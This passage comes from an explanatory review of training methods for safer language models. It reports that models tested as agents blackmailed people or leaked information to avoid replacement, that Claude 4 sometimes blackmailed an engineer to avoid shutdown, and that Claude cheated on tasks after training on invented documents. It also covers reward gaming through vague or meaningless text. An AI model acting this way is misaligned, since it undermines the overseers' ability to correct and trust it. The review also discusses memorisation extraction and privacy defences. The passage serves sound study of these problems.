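| summer, guided by a scout named Petrov. | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 1812 in 1812, in the year 1812. | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Quality alone would put the false sentence about Waterloo second. With both terms it comes last, behind even the repetitive one. If the best and worst attempts form the pair, with $y^+$ as the preferred one and $y^-$ as the rejected one, DPO raises

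$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid p)}\right)$$

The model therefore learns to increase the likelihood of the first-placed continuation relative to the fourth-placed one, compared with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. MLE would only have raised the probability of the original text.

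### Factuality and safety results

The main experiments continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps after it had completed ordinary pretraining. In the table, quality is how often GPT-OSS-120B chose a model's text over the starting model's. Higher is better in every column.

| Further training | Quality | Factuality | Safety | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 42.3 | 76.9 | 47.6 |
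| MLE on SlimPajama | 49.0 | 44.0 | 76.9 | 46.8 |
| MLE on RedPajama, which is less clean | 54.5 | 40.8 | 75.5 | 47.9 |
| Reward for quality | 86.3 | 43.6 | 84.9 | 50.8 |
| Reward for factuality and quality | 84.0 | 57.6 | 85.1 | 50.5 |
| Reward for safety and quality (RedPajama) | 73.6 | 38.0 | 91.1 | 49.1 |

Factuality improved substantially only when the judge rewarded it. The model trained for quality wrote much better text but was hardly more truthful, and the one trained for safety became less truthful. Training with MLE on the same data produced about a third of that loss. Safety, however, rose by 8 points when the judge rewarded only quality, compared with 14 points when it rewarded safety directly.

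The factuality score is an average of unlike measures. Some are win rates against the starting model, so a score of 57.6 doesn't mean that 57.6% of the model's statements are true. GPT-OSS-120B supplied both the training reward and most of the grades. It did not grade the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On these questions, the model's accuracy at picking the one true answer rose from 22.4% to 27.7%. This improvement is smaller than those on most of the other tests, but it is better evidence that the model became more truthful.

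Safety also improved less on XSTest's unsafe prompts, which ask for plainly harmful things, than the average suggests. The share of safe continuations on these prompts rose only from 39.5% to 49.0%, compared with a rise from 68.0% to 93.4% on unsafe passages from RedPajama. The researchers do not report whether these gains persist after post-training or benign fine-tuning.

### Safe nonsense

A model can also get a high safety score by writing nothing meaningful. When Tan and colleagues trained the model on just one of its own continuations of each prefix, with no judge, it collapsed into producing meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its safety score of 99.5 was the highest reported in the comparison, but it won only 2% of the time on quality. Safety scores are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of quality.

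This matters for the experiments that started from scratch, which are the closest to real pretraining. They used 21,000 steps and one attempt per prefix, and trained the model to imitate whichever candidate the judge scored higher instead of using DPO.

| Training from scratch | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
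| Rewritten text, no judge | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |
| Better of original and rewrite | 5.3 | 25.8 | 96.4 |
| Better of own attempt and rewrite | 32.4 | 12.1 | 97.5 |

Rewriting alone brought almost all of the improvement in safety, while the judge mainly improved quality. Even the best of these models usually lost to the fully pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter model. The results show that the loop can run from the beginning of pretraining, but not how well it would work over a full-length run. The researchers tested this setting only for safety.

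A new model's first attempts are mostly gibberish, so at first the judge usually picked the original or rewritten text. It picked the model's own attempts more often as they improved. A different kind of experiment also suggests that rewards can work early. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a billion-parameter model had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens when reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. However, some runs from such early checkpoints did not improve, depending on the random seed.

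### Teaching the model to judge itself

In a follow-up, Tan and colleagues trained the model to write a short assessment of each continuation, ending in "Safe" or "Unsafe". The model learned to do this by imitating the judge's reasoning. These assessments resemble the verdicts in Safety Reflection Pretraining, except that the model learns to assess its own writing instead of web pages.

The model's ordinary output scored 94.6 for safety, up from 91.1 in the main experiment. A rerun of the original method under more similar conditions scored 92.7, so the assessments probably added about 2 points. When the model wrote eight continuations and kept the one it rated safest, the score reached 98.2. Much of this gain comes from having eight tries, since the rerun model reached 96.8 when an external judge chose among eight of its continuations.

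As the model became safer, most of its training examples for self-assessment were labeled "Safe", and it began to give that verdict almost regardless of the text. The researchers fixed this by training only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe continuation.

The ability to judge truth transferred less well between subjects. The team also trained a model with 8 billion parameters to judge its own answers in mathematics, where a program could check them. On graduate-level science questions, its judgments were correct 51.8% of the time, which is about chance. In one example, the model rejected a correct answer because the answer differed from its own wrong guess.

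### The cost of writing and judging

MLE needs only existing text, whereas this method has the model generate many continuations and a second model compare them. Sixteen continuations of a prefix form 120 possible pairs. If each of the 256 items in a batch is one prefix, the 2,000 steps of the factuality experiment required about a billion generated tokens and 61 million comparisons, for suffixes containing only about 66 million tokens of original text. Applying the same procedure to all of SafeLM's 600 billion training tokens would take more than 500 billion comparisons.

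Developers can use less compute, but some ways of doing so worsen results more than others. Factuality was 46.2 with two attempts per prefix, 56.9 with eight and 57.6 with sixteen, so going from eight to sixteen helped little. Comparing all eight attempts with a single reference text, instead of with one another, lowered factuality only to 55.7 but reduced the quality win rate from 83.1% to 64.2%. In the quality experiments, the win rate was 72.1% with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge and 84.3% with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

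Tan and colleagues accept that their method is slower than ordinary pretraining, but argue that it will be worthwhile as compute grows and developers run out of new text. They do not report a comparison in which the MLE baseline gets the same total compute, which a developer would need in order to choose between the two.

### Pleasing the judge, or copying it

Before fine-tuning, the candidate quality judges tended to favour continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the context, and a model trained on their scores could pick up this bias. The factuality judge is instructed to ignore plausible text that is off topic, so a model could improve its score by making vague statements that nobody can check. Some of the evaluation prompts also forbid penalising generic answers, so the tests could miss this change. The quality reward discourages empty text, but it comes from the same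 judge. The researchers report no human ratings of the finished models, which would help show whether these problems occurred.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from having a better model as a teacher. The researchers deny that they are merely distilling a larger model, that is, training the small model to imitate it. They point out that the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored only 26.3 on factuality and 71.0 on safety, well below their 1.4-billion-parameter models. But the judges were post-trained models, one with about 120 billion parameters, so a base model is the wrong comparison. Llama also did slightly better than the factuality-trained model on TruthfulQA and on FActScore, a test of factual biographies. Its average was low largely because it won only 8% to 15% of comparisons on HaluEval, another set of factuality tests.

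In the safety experiments, some of the gain could come from imitating the rewrites. Training on them alone, without a judge, raised the safety score from 76.9 to 86.5, about two thirds of the full improvement. In the factuality experiments, the model was not trained on any text from a stronger model. The judge, which had access to the original text, only chose one pair from 16 attempts, which conveys less than 8 bits of information per prefix. These experiments therefore distilled judgements rather than writing, but they still depended on a capable judge, which somebody first had to pretrain and post-train in the usual way.

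### Rewards for predicting the text

Most research on reinforcement learning in pretraining rewards a model for predicting the training text, usually after letting it reason, rather than for being truthful or safe. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model a reward of 1 if its prediction matched what came next in the text and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy on the hardest tokens rose from 20.4% to 23.8%. The model had learned to reason before this training, and the text consisted of competition mathematics, so the experiment was not pretraining in the usual sense.

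Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used a more graded reward. If the model writes a thought $c$ before predicting token $x_t$, the reward is

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar p$ is the prediction of a slightly older copy of the model without the thought. The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text left it at 30.9%. To match the compute, the researchers also gave an ordinary baseline 35 times as much data, and their method still did better. That ratio gives an idea of how expensive it is to generate text during training, even though they rewarded only one token per document.

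These rewards don't reflect human preferences. In the forum post about the library, a thought that raises the probability of "idiot" from 0.1 to 0.4 earns a reward of log 4, or about 1.4, just as it would for a harmless word. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in prediction loss, so the target is still the same as in MLE. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses a reward model, but only to check whether a predicted passage means the same as the original. As *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) points out, raw text has no objective signal of correctness, so these methods use prediction itself as a substitute reward.

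Dong and colleagues consider this an advantage because a fixed rule is harder for a model to exploit than a learned reward model. However, the reward favours a misconception whenever the text contains one. Self-Improving Pretraining only partly avoids this problem. Its factuality judge may use general knowledge but treats the original suffix as the main authority, so an error in the training text can still count as the truth.

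### Telling the model where text comes from

A cheaper approach is to leave the text alone and tell the model who wrote it and when. "The president announced a new policy yesterday" is neither true nor false until the reader knows the country and the date. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *JT-Safe-V2*, at the Chinese laboratory JIUTIAN Research, put such information in front of the training text, including its source, subject, date and credibility. They call the result Data with World Context. If $m$ is the added information, the objective is

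$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}}(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid m,x_{<t})$$

The model reads $m$ but doesn't learn to predict it, whereas in conditional training the model also learns to predict the control tokens. As with web addresses used as labels, the model can learn that different sources make different claims without blending them into one. The newest version adds notes on the reasoning in a text and its intended audience.

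The published evidence for an effect on truthfulness comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. When the researchers continued pretraining from an existing checkpoint with and without the added information, it improved results on three tests of knowledge, but they did not report TruthfulQA. In a separate comparison, they included or omitted the information during fine-tuning:

| Model | TruthfulQA without | TruthfulQA with | Chinese SimpleQA without | Chinese SimpleQA with |
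|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT-Safe-V2-35B | 81.5 | 86.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.2 | 87.0 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4 | 83.7 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.3 | 84.7 | 68.6 | 68.8 |

JT-Safe-V2 gained more than the three Qwen models, perhaps because its pretraining data already included this kind of information. But the models differ in many other ways, so isolating the cause would require comparing JT-Safe-V2 with a version pretrained without the information. Feng and colleagues also state that JT-Safe-V2 has the highest TruthfulQA score in their main evaluation, but their results show that it scored 81.57 and Qwen3-235B scored 81.88.

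A credibility label applies to a source rather than to each sentence. This takes much less work, since one rating can cover a whole website, but reliable sources make mistakes and unreliable ones are often right. In post-training, the same team checks individual answers more directly by comparing them with evidence retrieved from the training data and trusted websites. A pretraining judge could do the same and would then depend less on its own memory and the original text, but every search would add computation to a method that already needs millions of judgements.

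## Limiting what the model memorises about people

"Leaking personal information" can mean either writing text that looks like personal information, such as an invented email address, or reproducing a real person's details from the training data. An invented address is usually harmless, but giving out a real one even once can expose its owner.

Korbak and colleagues said they included personal information in the 2023 comparison because models can reproduce real details, but their score counted detected names, addresses and similar items per character, whether or not they came from the training data. If one of a model's 4,096 samples contained a real, private phone number in 500 characters of text, the average would rise by about 0.0000005, compared with a score of 0.0013 for conditional training. A model that kept inventing email addresses would score far worse.

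The 2023 attacks did not fill this gap, because their prompts did not come from the training data. A model is most likely to reproduce a passage from a training document when the prompt contains the words that preceded it. A direct test would give each model the text leading up to a real phone number in its training data and check whether it continues with the right digits. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the five objectives. Models with 124 million parameters would probably reproduce little, so any differences between the objectives might appear only in larger models.

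### Measuring memorisation

Carlini and colleagues define a string $s$ as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains some $k$-token prefix $p$ followed by $s$, and the model continues $p$ with exactly $s$ when it always picks the most likely next token. In their tests $s$ was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

They applied this test to the GPT-Neo models, trained on the Pile, using a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised it. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Passages that occurred more often in the training data were more likely to be extractable, but the models also reproduced some that occurred only a few times. *Shared Path* (2025) found broadly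 similar effects of size and prompt length in multilingual models, with a few exceptions.

A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorised it. GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's correct completions were number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A good test of memorisation therefore needs a control model that was not trained on the text.

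The test can also miss leaks, because a model may give out the right phone number in a reworded sentence. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a filter that blocked every verbatim copy of the training text. Slightly altered prompts that asked for a different style still got the model to reveal memorised information.

### The goldfish loss

If a model never practises predicting one token of a passage, it has to guess that token when it recites the passage, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, turned this idea into a training objective, the goldfish loss. It leaves out about one token in every $k$:

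$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\,\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $G_t$ is 0 for an omitted token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens not omitted. As in Rathi and Radford's loss masking, the model still receives the omitted tokens as context, but here the choice of tokens is arbitrary.

The choice of which tokens to omit from the loss must also be the same every time a passage appears. If it were random on each pass, every token would eventually count toward the loss, and the model would learn the whole passage. Hans and colleagues therefore compute a hash, a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but depends only on the previous $h$ tokens, and omit the next token from the loss if the hash is below $1/k$.

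Suppose a web page contains the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789", the number takes up four tokens, and $k=4$. The values below are illustrative. The last two columns show how likely each token is when the model recites the page.

| Token | Hash | Counts in training | Probability after MLE | Probability after goldfish training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555 | 0.62 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| - | 0.81 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
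| 67 | 0.13 | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 89 | 0.47 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The model trained with MLE outputs the full number 96% of the time, and the goldfish model about 1% of the time. But this protection depends partly on chance. With $k=4$, there is a 32% chance that all four tokens of a number count towards the loss, and the model can then learn the number as it would under MLE. If the number also appears on another page after different words, the hashes change, and the token that was left out of the loss will probably count there. An attacker could also try all hundred values for the missing digits and see which one leads the model to assign the highest probability to the rest of the number.

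Short details are harder to protect than long passages. Hans and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives a probability of 0.999 to memorised tokens and 0.95 to tokens omitted from the loss, with $k=3$. The chance of reproducing 256 tokens without a mistake falls from 77% under MLE to 1%, but for 16 tokens it falls only from 98% to 75%.

The goldfish loss worked well on long passages in experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained 100 times over on 100 Wikipedia articles memorised 84 of them with the standard objective and none with the goldfish loss at $k=4$. In another experiment, models with 1.1 billion parameters were pretrained on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With $k$ at 3 or 4, the models reproduced these passages hardly better than a control model that had never seen them.

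Goldfish training is less effective against an attacker who already has a text and wants to know whether the model trained on it. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a simple attack identified more than 95% of the training passages for the standard model and fewer than 10% for the goldfish models. A stronger attack, which also accounted for how easily each text could be compressed, still identified well over 60% for the goldfish models. This could matter if, for example, a text's presence in the dataset reveals that somebody wrote on a patients' forum.

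The goldfish loss moderately increases the amount of text needed for training. With $k=4$, a model has to read 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. The researchers found no systematic loss on standard benchmarks, but they left open whether the method would work in much larger models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that when models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters were trained further, the goldfish loss reduced exact repetition to about the level of the control text. Repetition still rose slightly in the largest model, probably because it had already learned the omitted tokens when it first trained on Wikipedia. If so, the method works best from the start of pretraining.

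### Apertus: the goldfish loss at full scale

Apertus, a pair of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, is the largest test of the goldfish loss in pretraining. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens each. They omitted only 2% of tokens from the loss ($k=50$), using a hash of the previous 50 tokens to decide which to omit. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports the experiments behind these settings.

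To measure memorisation, the team inserted passages from old books into the training data, each between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the models the beginning of each passage and used Rouge-L to compare the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. Rouge-L is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, divided by the length of the original. The sequence can have gaps between its tokens, so even unrelated texts score above zero.

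| Model | Training objective | Rouge-L after 128 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter test model | MLE | Above 0.95 for most passages |
| 8-billion-parameter test model | Goldfish | Below 0.4 |
| Apertus 70B | Goldfish | 0.19 |

Apertus scored 0.18 on passages it had never seen, so 128 exposures made almost no difference. The test models suggest that this protection did little harm to performance. After training on 83 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter goldfish model scored 66.6% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation, compared with 65.7% for the standard model. It also did slightly better on most of the other tests. The final Apertus 70B assistant averaged 51.4% on a set of held-out tests, well below the 65.8% of Llama 3.3 70B, but the two models differ in so many ways that this gap is weak evidence of the goldfish loss's effect.

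The method failed on 22 of the 10,672 planted passages. All 22 came from much-copied works such as the Bible, the US Constitution and Shakespeare's plays. The web contains many versions of these texts, and a single extra line break changes the hash, so tokens left out of training in one version are trained on in another. The method could fail for the same reason on contact details copied from site to site.

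These results also provide little evidence about whether the model memorises phone numbers. With 2% of tokens omitted from the loss, a four-token number has a 92% chance of having all its tokens included. The team planted synthetic personal information in the training data, but the memorisation results they published are for the books. For privacy they relied mainly on cleaning the data beforehand, and they presented the goldfish loss largely as a safeguard against reproducing copyrighted work.

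### Differentially private training

The goldfish loss makes recitation unlikely but, as Hans and colleagues acknowledge, guarantees nothing. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that the finished model would have been almost as likely to turn out the same way without any one training example. Let $M$ be the training procedure, which involves chance, $D$ the dataset, and $D'$ the same dataset with one example blanked out. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

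$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. If $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta$ is negligible, a model that would have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing somebody's number without the example has at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance with it. Unlike most safeguards added in post-training, this guarantee survives fine-tuning on other data, which adds no information about the example.

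Training achieves this by changing how each batch of examples updates the model. Normally, each example produces a gradient, a list of the parameter changes that would make its text more probable, and the update follows their average. Differentially private training adds two steps:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right]$$

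Here $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ and $B$ is the number of examples in the batch. The program first clips every gradient to a length of at most $C$, so that no example can change the model by more than a fixed amount. It then adds random noise proportional to $C$, with $\sigma$ setting the strength. The model can still learn a rule of grammar, because thousands of examples push it in the same direction, but a phone number that occurs once contributes to only one clipped gradient, which the noise hides.

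### VaultGemma

Google used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) states a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To keep the noise small relative to the useful signal, each update used about 518,000 sequences. Over 100,000 updates, this comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the dataset, compared with 0.6 trillion tokens for SafeLM, a larger model.

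Google prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and detected no memorisation, even when it allowed small differences from the original. All the earlier and later Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some text. But VaultGemma was much less capable than Gemma 3, a model of the same size with ordinary training:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
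|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |

Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. A large loss on TriviaQA is still expected, because the noise hides rare facts on any subject, not just those about people. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found VaultGemma less accurate when writing about science, with an average factuality score of 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Developers who want a model to be both private and truthful may therefore have to give up some of one for the other.

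The guarantee applies to each training sequence rather than to each person. Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains that the model answers essentially as if it had never been trained on a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. This often matches what people want, since well-known facts are repeated and private ones are rare. The protection fails when somebody's home address appears on dozens of websites. Repeated copies count as separate sequences, and the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ grows with each copy. Five copies raise it from 7.4 to about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. The sampling procedure could also include a document up to seven times, though fewer than three was usual.

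Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested this weakness in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which has a similar training recipe but twice as many parameters, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. The study had no control model, so it is unclear how many of these passages were simply predictable, but one was the second half of a long string of random-looking characters, which no model could have guessed. The result is consistent with Google's guarantee, but it shows that the guarantee covers little once text is repeated.

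Diwan and colleagues also gave the model 200 short prompts such as "You can call Alice at". Two replies contained details that the researchers could match to real people through a web search. They could not tell whether the model had memorised these details, because Google has not published the training data. A common first name and a plausible employer can also match somebody by chance.

### Cleaning the data first, or removing details later

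Developers can also remove personal details before training or try to make a finished model forget them. The four approaches offer very different assurances.

| Method | What it can guarantee | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Removing details from the data | The model cannot memorise a detail if every copy is gone | Details that the detector misses |
| Goldfish loss | Nothing formal, though long passages rarely come out whole | Short details and texts with several versions |
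| Differentially private training | A limit on the influence of any one sequence | Details repeated in many sequences |
| Unlearning after training | Usually nothing formal | Details that nobody has listed |

Cleaning removes only the personal information that the detector finds. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used fixed patterns to replace email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers. These patterns do not cover names, phone numbers or home addresses. The team also left code and mathematics uncleaned because the patterns produced too many false positives there, although source code often includes programmers' email addresses. A broader detector such as Scrubadub would catch more, but deleting every name would also remove historical figures such as Napoleon from the training data.

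These methods can be combined. Google filtered some personal information out of VaultGemma's data before training the model with differential privacy. Removing duplicate documents would help with repeated text, where differential privacy is weakest, though near-copies are hard to find. A developer could also omit every token of a detected phone number from the objective, which would protect short details better than omitting 2% of tokens at random.

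Differentially private fine-tuning can't remove details that a model memorised in pretraining, because it protects only the fine-tuning data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that unlearning needs a list of what to remove and can damage other abilities. They add that blocking known sensitive outputs leaves the information in the parameters. They also cite an attack in which fine-tuning on a small dataset made post-trained models, including GPT-4, output thousands of training examples.

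Unlearning has one practical advantage, which is that it can be used after pretraining. A person may ask a company to delete their details years later. To be certain the details are gone, the company would have to remove them from the data and train the model again. Until then, it can at least block the details on its own servers.

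## Adding documents about how AI systems should behave

A language model learns from its training text what AI systems are like. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave like the AI systems in that text. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, warned that writing about deceptive or power-hungry AI could therefore help produce such AI, an idea known as the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis. One possible remedy is to add documents about AI systems that behave well. These documents describe what an AI system does and why, unlike SafeLM's moral essays, which explain why certain acts are harmful.

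Turner has called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about future AI, published a sceptical reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025). It argues that post-training has far more influence than pretraining, since today's assistants behave much as their developers trained them to and not like film robots. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents about Claude cheating on its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

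### Four training sets

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in pretraining. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. Developers call this shorter second stage midtraining. The four main training sets differed in what they contained about AI:

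- ordinary text, for which the researchers reused the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*;
- filtered text, from which a word list had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the web documents;
- ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly;
- ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well.

To measure the effect, the researchers used 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the designing system's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from blogs, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook on the subject. For each question in the first group, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, in the form of news reports, research papers or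 film plots in which an AI system faces a similar choice. They wrote none for the textbook questions.

The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned answer. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and DPO on general conversations, including some safety examples.

| Added documents | When added | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
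|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| None, AI text filtered out | | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| | A final billion tokens | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| | A final billion tokens | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

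Adding good documents throughout training worked much better than filtering, and the effect extended to the textbook questions. After post-training, the difference from the ordinary model was smaller but still more than 20 percentage points.

The results are weaker evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm. The ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding bad documents throughout training raised this only to 51%. Models chose the misaligned answer clearly more than half the time only when the bad documents were added late in training.

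After post-training, the model with bad documents throughout behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made bad behaviour easier to correct, as Li, Chen and colleagues had found with toxic text. In an earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, the model with bad documents remained worse after post-training (60% against 46%), but it had received them only in midtraining, so this does not necessarily contradict their suggestion. The later results for midtraining are similar.

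Strong conventional training may achieve much of the same improvement without these documents. OLMo 3 7B, the open model whose post-training the researchers had largely copied, was not trained on them and picked the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, about as often as the test models that were. OLMo 3 differs from the test models in other ways too, so this result does not show which part of its training was responsible.

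Models trained with the documents did somewhat worse on tests of general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when good documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, accuracy fell from 66% to 55%, not far above guessing. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so part of these differences could be due to chance.

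### Documents that resemble the test

The language models wrote the documents from the test questions, so a model could do well on those questions by learning the expected answers. The textbook questions are only a partial check on this, because Claude wrote them in the same format and about the same kinds of risk as the others.

A commenter on the earlier draft suspected that this resemblance explained much of the effect, because more general stories about good AI had worked poorly. In one set of stories, characters from old novels, such as Huckleberry Finn, had a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Tice and colleagues concede that resemblance to the test may be the main reason their other documents did better. They also note that much of a story is plot and scenery, while a short article can be entirely about what the AI system did.

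The good documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in general. A model that answers the multiple-choice questions correctly might still act differently when it has email, tools and a task to finish, but the researchers' models were not capable enough to test this.

### Midtraining is not "from the start"

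Midtraining begins after the main pretraining run, when the model has already learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text. Good results from adding the documents at this stage are therefore evidence that the documents work, but not that developers have to add them earlier.

Tice and colleagues are unusual in having tested adding documents both throughout training and only in the final stage. The first approach used 5.5 billion tokens of documents, eleven times as many as the second. Yet after post-training, the two models picked the misaligned answer 13.2% and 15.2% of the time, respectively, and 9.3% and 9.4% when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Adding documents only in midtraining did worse, at 24.2% without the instruction and 13.8% with it. A big advantage of waiting until the final stage is that developers can change the documents without a new pretraining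 run.

The company studies below, and the work on model specifications, all add their documents after the main run.

### Explaining the values before showing the behaviour

Example conversations often show a behaviour without giving the reason for it. A model that learns to recommend cream cheese might have learned to favour cheap food or American food. Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced Model Spec Midtraining in 2026. This method trains the model first on synthetic documents that explain its model spec, the developer's account of how the model should behave and why, and then on example conversations. The documents are meant to determine which lesson the model draws from the conversations.

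The best-known results come from tests of agentic misalignment. In these, a model works as an agent inside a fictional company, finds that it faces replacement or a conflict with its goal, and has an opportunity to blackmail somebody or leak information. Li, Wichers and colleagues reported that misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the released models again and got similar figures:

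| Model | Measured by | Before | Example conversations only | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Li, Wichers and colleagues | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| | Baines and colleagues | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Li, Wichers and colleagues | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| | Baines and colleagues | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The headline figures are sound, but they combine the effects of the documents and the conversations. The documents made a very large difference on Qwen2.5, but on Qwen3 the conversations alone account for 37 of the 40 percentage points in the second set of measurements.

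Baines and colleagues also repeated the cream cheese experiment on six models. If the documents really change what a model learns from the conversations, the two together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For a trait $T$, such as favouring affordable things, this means

$$T(\text{both})-T(\text{conversations})-T(\text{documents})+T(\text{neither})>0$$

where each term is the strength of the trait after that training. With six models and two traits there were twelve cases. Six showed a clear positive effect, one was marginal and five showed none. The mechanism appears to be real but unreliable, at least in this setting.

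### Teaching Claude its constitution

Anthropic applied similar ideas to Claude after finding that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap in post-training, where nearly all the safety examples were ordinary chats with no tools or tasks. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. They support this with a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI agent in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

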